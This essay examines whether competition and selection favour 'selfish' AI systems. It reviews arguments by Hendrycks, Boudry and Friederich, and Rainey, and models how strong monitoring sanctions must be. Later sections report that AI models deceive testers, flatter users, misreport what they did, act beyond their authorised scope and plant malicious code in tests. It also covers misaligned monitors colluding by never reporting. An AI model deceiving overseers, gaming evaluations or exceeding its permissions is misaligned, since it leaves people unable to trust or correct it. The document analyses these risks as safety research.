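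AI systems that could do research without people would still need a physical way to build power stations, but their research might provide one sooner. Software is much of what holds robots back, and a large number of automated researchers could work on it. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest that AI could first direct human workers, for instance by telling an inexperienced electrician what to do at each step, and later replace them with robots that build more robots.

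How quickly robots could replace human workers would depend on how long the robots took to double in number. A million capable robots would have to double about 12 times to match the world's 3.5 billion workers. That would take 12 years if the number doubled every year, and 36 if it doubled every three years. But AI does not need schools, restaurants or most farms. If ten million robots could run everything AI requires, fewer than four doublings would be enough.

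Industry can grow very fast when a government gives it priority. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 95,000 in 1944. But they hired millions of people to do it, and a robot industry would have to expand without human workers to make AI independent.

AI may therefore be able to do its own research years before it can make its own chips. In those years, AI companies could manage without most of their scientists but would still need people to build, wire and repair things. If beginners could do each of these jobs with instructions from AI, companies such as ASML and TSMC and the governments that control their exports would have most of the leverage, provided they were willing to give up sales to use it.

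## Whether selection favours AI systems that take more, and what stops them

A company such as ASML could use its leverage against AI as a whole, because every advanced chip depends on its machines. But some AI systems may take more from people than others do. If those systems also spread faster, they will gradually replace the rest, through the same process of selection that produced the cuckoo. This would happen even if most developers build systems that treat people well.

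### What natural selection requires

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, offspring must tend to resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. The conditions do not require genes, or even living things. Suppose one program in a hundred has a quirk that makes the number of programs with it double every week, while the number of other programs grows by half each week. Programs with the quirk will make up 15 per cent of the total after ten weeks and 76 per cent after twenty.

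*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies train different models, and customers adapt them to different jobs. New models resemble old ones because developers modify existing models or reuse their designs and training data. Some models gain far more users than others, and competitors imitate the successful ones. Inheritance doesn't require exact copying. After Google's Chrome had beaten Internet Explorer, Microsoft based its new browser on the same technology as Chrome, so part of Chrome's design spread through a rival's product.

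### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He expects competition to favour such systems because an agent with fewer restrictions has more options. For example, one company might tell the agent that manages its taxes never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents would do the same thing on most days, but the second would save its owner more money whenever it could cheat unnoticed. Companies that used the second agent would grow faster, and others would copy them.

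He describes two other traits that could help a system spread. One is seeming useful without being useful, since people reward an AI for answers they believe are true. The other is being hard to switch off, which can happen without anyone designing for it. A firm that needs to save money will probably remove an agent it can take out in an afternoon rather than one it has built into its payroll.

If this is right, less careful developers will outcompete careful ones, so caution by some developers won't be enough. Hendrycks sees signs of this in the history of AI. In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion using explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to neural networks, which perform better but are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up a safety property for performance, but not that the models became more selfish, since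 a program that nobody understands may still do exactly what its users want.

### Developers as breeders

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions leave out who does the selecting. Dogs meet all three conditions, but people decided which dogs could breed. They killed many aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, so selection favoured obedience. Developers likewise decide which models to release, copy and retire. If they reject models that deceive people or seek power, those traits become a disadvantage.

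Boudry and Friederich define domestication by control over reproduction, so a domesticated AI need not be safe. Some breeders have deliberately bred vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich also think that AI evolves less like a wild species than Hendrycks suggests. Companies borrow ideas from competitors and engineers can redesign a whole system at once, whereas most changes in nature are small and pass from parent to offspring.

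An AI system would "go feral" if it copied itself without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous, but disagree with him about systems that people still control, including those that companies sell in a fiercely competitive market. Flying became safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers preferred safe airlines. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security and contributed to its bankruptcy.

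However, most of the people at risk on an unsafe plane are the airline's own customers. A nuclear power station also endangers people who don't buy its electricity, and they rely on regulators for protection. Many harms from AI are more like those from a power station. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may also be harder to make safe than planes or reactors because it can fail in many more ways and its developers do not fully understand how it works.

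They answer the second point by noting that farmers bred plants and animals successfully for thousands of years without understanding genetics, although the results were sometimes poisonous. In 1967, American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps but was high in a natural toxin, and they withdrew it three years later. The breeders had selected for the qualities they measured, and the toxin was not among them. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o, when users' ratings helped make it flatter people.

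An AI system could work out what its developers were selecting for and behave well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the argument presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They also see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations of models without developers noticing and selecting against it.

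The first reply answers Hendrycks's explanation, but a model can end up deceiving its testers without a hidden plan. Suppose developers retrain a model until it stops failing a test for dishonesty. They will keep any change that produces a pass, including one that only makes the dishonesty harder to detect. They would still control which models are reproduced, but they would be selecting for concealment without knowing it.

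### Could a person and an AI become one unit?

Selection could also align the interests of people and AI. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that a person and a personal AI could become a single unit of evolution. This happened to mitochondria and the cells they live in, which now reproduce together.

An experiment with bacteria shows how selection can act on a partnership. Researchers in Rainey's group put a mixture of red and green bacteria, identical apart from their fluorescent colour, into 60 small wells. Every two days, they picked 30 of the mixtures and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the green bacteria had replaced the red ones in every well after 35 rounds, because they grew slightly faster. When they picked the mixtures closest to an even balance, both colours survived, because selection between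 mixtures outweighed the green bacteria's advantage within each one.

For people and AI to evolve as a unit, children would have to inherit their parents' AI as well as their genes. Rainey suggests that the contents of a parent's device, including whatever its algorithms had learned from that parent, could pass to a device given to the child. The law might require this. Families whose AI helped them raise more children would then leave more copies of that AI, and over the generations people and devices would become more dependent on each other. Rainey thinks inheritance from one parent would probably work best, as it does for mitochondria, because AI inherited from both parents could conflict.

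Some parents already hand down a phone with their apps on it, but this falls far short of the inheritance the proposal requires. Millions of families use the same few models, and the companies that run them can change every copy overnight. The assistant that parents use today would also be obsolete long before a child born now grew up.

If families passed on their own AI systems, and the systems had no other way to spread, an AI could not benefit from ruining its family. But selection would favour systems that increased the number of children in the family, not their happiness. An assistant that cut a couple off from their friends and persuaded them to have six children would be strongly favoured. Rainey also worries that governments or religious groups could tamper with what parents pass on.

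### How soybeans punish bacteria

Partners that reproduce separately need some other way to discourage each other from cheating. One is partner choice, as when a fish stops visiting a cleaner wrasse that bites. Another is a sanction, in which the host penalises an existing partner for cheating.

The roots of soybeans and other legumes have small lumps called nodules, where bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. The plant feeds them in return. Making usable nitrogen takes energy, so a bacterium that took the food and supplied no nitrogen could, in principle, grow faster than its neighbours.

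Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, tested whether soybeans prevent this. They replaced the nitrogen around some roots with argon, which the bacteria cannot use, and so turned normally cooperative bacteria into cheats. The bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half. The researchers repeated the test on whole plants, half root systems and single nodules, and a plant could evidently punish one nodule while still feeding the others. Their measurements suggested that it did so by reducing the nodule's oxygen supply.

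The cheating bacteria belonged to the same strain as the cooperating ones, so the plants must have responded to the missing nitrogen rather than to the type of bacterium. A cheat would therefore gain nothing by looking like a cooperator. But people who judge a chatbot by how helpful it sounds can be misled by one that only sounds helpful.

### How large a sanction has to be

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* includes a calculation of how strong sanctions on AI must be. Suppose an aligned variant of an AI system leaves people 0.2 of the resources it controls and keeps 0.8. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Monitors detect the misaligned variant with probability *q*, and it then loses a fraction *σ* of its resources. On average it keeps

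1 − *σq*

Each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. The misaligned one therefore spreads if the expected sanction, *σq*, is less than the 0.2 that the aligned one leaves to people. If detection costs a variant half its resources, the results are:

| Chance of detection | Expected sanction | Misaligned variant keeps | Aligned variant keeps | Misaligned variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Dies out |
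| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Neither spreads nor shrinks |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Spreads |

A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection. If a variant lost everything when caught, a detection rate of 0.3 would be more than enough. But the more generous the aligned systems are, the stronger the sanctions must be. If they left people 0.4 of their resources, an expected sanction of 0.25 would no longer protect them.

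Companies increasingly use AI to check AI. Suppose the monitors come from the same population as the systems they monitor, and misaligned monitors never report anything. If a fraction *z* of the population is misaligned, a detection rate of 0.5 falls to 0.5 × (1 − *z*). The expected sanction is then 0.25 × (1 − *z*), which equals 0.2 when *z* is 0.2.

This creates a tipping point when a fifth of the systems are misaligned. If a tenth are, the sanction is 0.225 and the misaligned systems die out. If three-tenths are, it is 0.175 and they take over. The same rules can therefore work for years and then fail after one bad batch of models pushes the misaligned share past a fifth. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

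Sanctions may also weaken as AI becomes better at avoiding detection. Mohseni simulated a population in which four-fifths of the systems began with an alignment of at least 0.99, while capability rose and detection became less reliable. People fell below their baseline three-quarters of the way along this path when there was no selection among the systems, and less than a third of the way along when selection was fast. These timings depend on the chosen settings.

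A few very well-aligned systems would not solve the problem. In another of Mohseni's results, several AI systems care about people to different degrees and decide how much to give them. Each prefers that the others give. Those that give also grow more slowly, so they control a shrinking share of the resources. If even one system with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to a level that at best matches their baseline.

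The weakest assumption is that an AI system loses whatever it leaves to people. A company selling a useful chatbot gets some of that value back because satisfied customers return. If the aligned variant got back half of the 0.2 it leaves to people, it would effectively keep 0.9, and an expected sanction of 0.15 would be enough to stop the misaligned variant. Commercial competition can therefore support mutualism, provided customers can tell which systems treat them well.

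### Which sanctions work today

**Customers** can impose the heaviest sanction, because a product without customers has no revenue, but only if they notice the harm and are willing to leave. Seeing through the companion apps' curiosity hook did not make people more willing to leave, and warning parents about AI hardly changed what they would pay for it, so better information alone may not lead customers to impose a sanction.

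Developers can withhold a model before anyone depends on it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions.

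This is good evidence for Boudry and Friederich, since a developer found harmful traits and refused to release the model that had them. But the sanction was limited. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI is still refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. The refinement could remove the faults or preserve them in a form that the tests miss. One company's decision also has no effect on a rival that sets a lower standard.

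How well sanctions work during training also depends on how quickly developers apply them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a separate incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system worked well and raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. That delay may not matter when an agent is talking to a chatbot, but it would matter a great deal if the agent were copying itself to other computers.

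**Outside evaluators** can find what a developer has missed or prefers not to publicise. The UK AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations that gave it the opportunity, but no instruction, to plant malicious code in other people's software. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which went through a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and did it anyway.

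The three results challenge Boudry and Friederich's expectation that developers would notice a harmful trait and select against it, because the trait became more common from one model to the next. They do not measure how the released products behave, since the institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation. OpenAI did eventually act, by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

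An evaluator's report leads to a sanction only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the institute had tested it, although with safeguards that the tests had left out. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but most evaluators can only publish their findings or tell the developer. Auditors also have a conflict of interest if the company they audit pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage investments while collecting fees from the banks that sold them.

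### When the market rewards the harmful trait

The fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market is closely related to something customers want. Digital Trends reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A programmer who leaves an agent working overnight does not want it to stop at ten o'clock to ask a question. If she chooses the agent that finishes most often, she may also be choosing the one that ignores the most restrictions, and she will find out only when it deletes something or breaks into another company's system.

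Flattering users and making a system hard to remove are also profitable. A developer can avoid both, but it may lose business to competitors that do not. In these cases, customers act as the breeders by choosing systems with traits that harm them.

Customers have even less reason to punish an AI system that harms somebody else. If a garage's AI system talked drivers into unnecessary repairs, the garage would be happy to renew its contract with the company that sold the system. The drivers could go to another garage if they realised what had happened. If they didn't realise, only an inspector or a court would be likely to impose a sanction.
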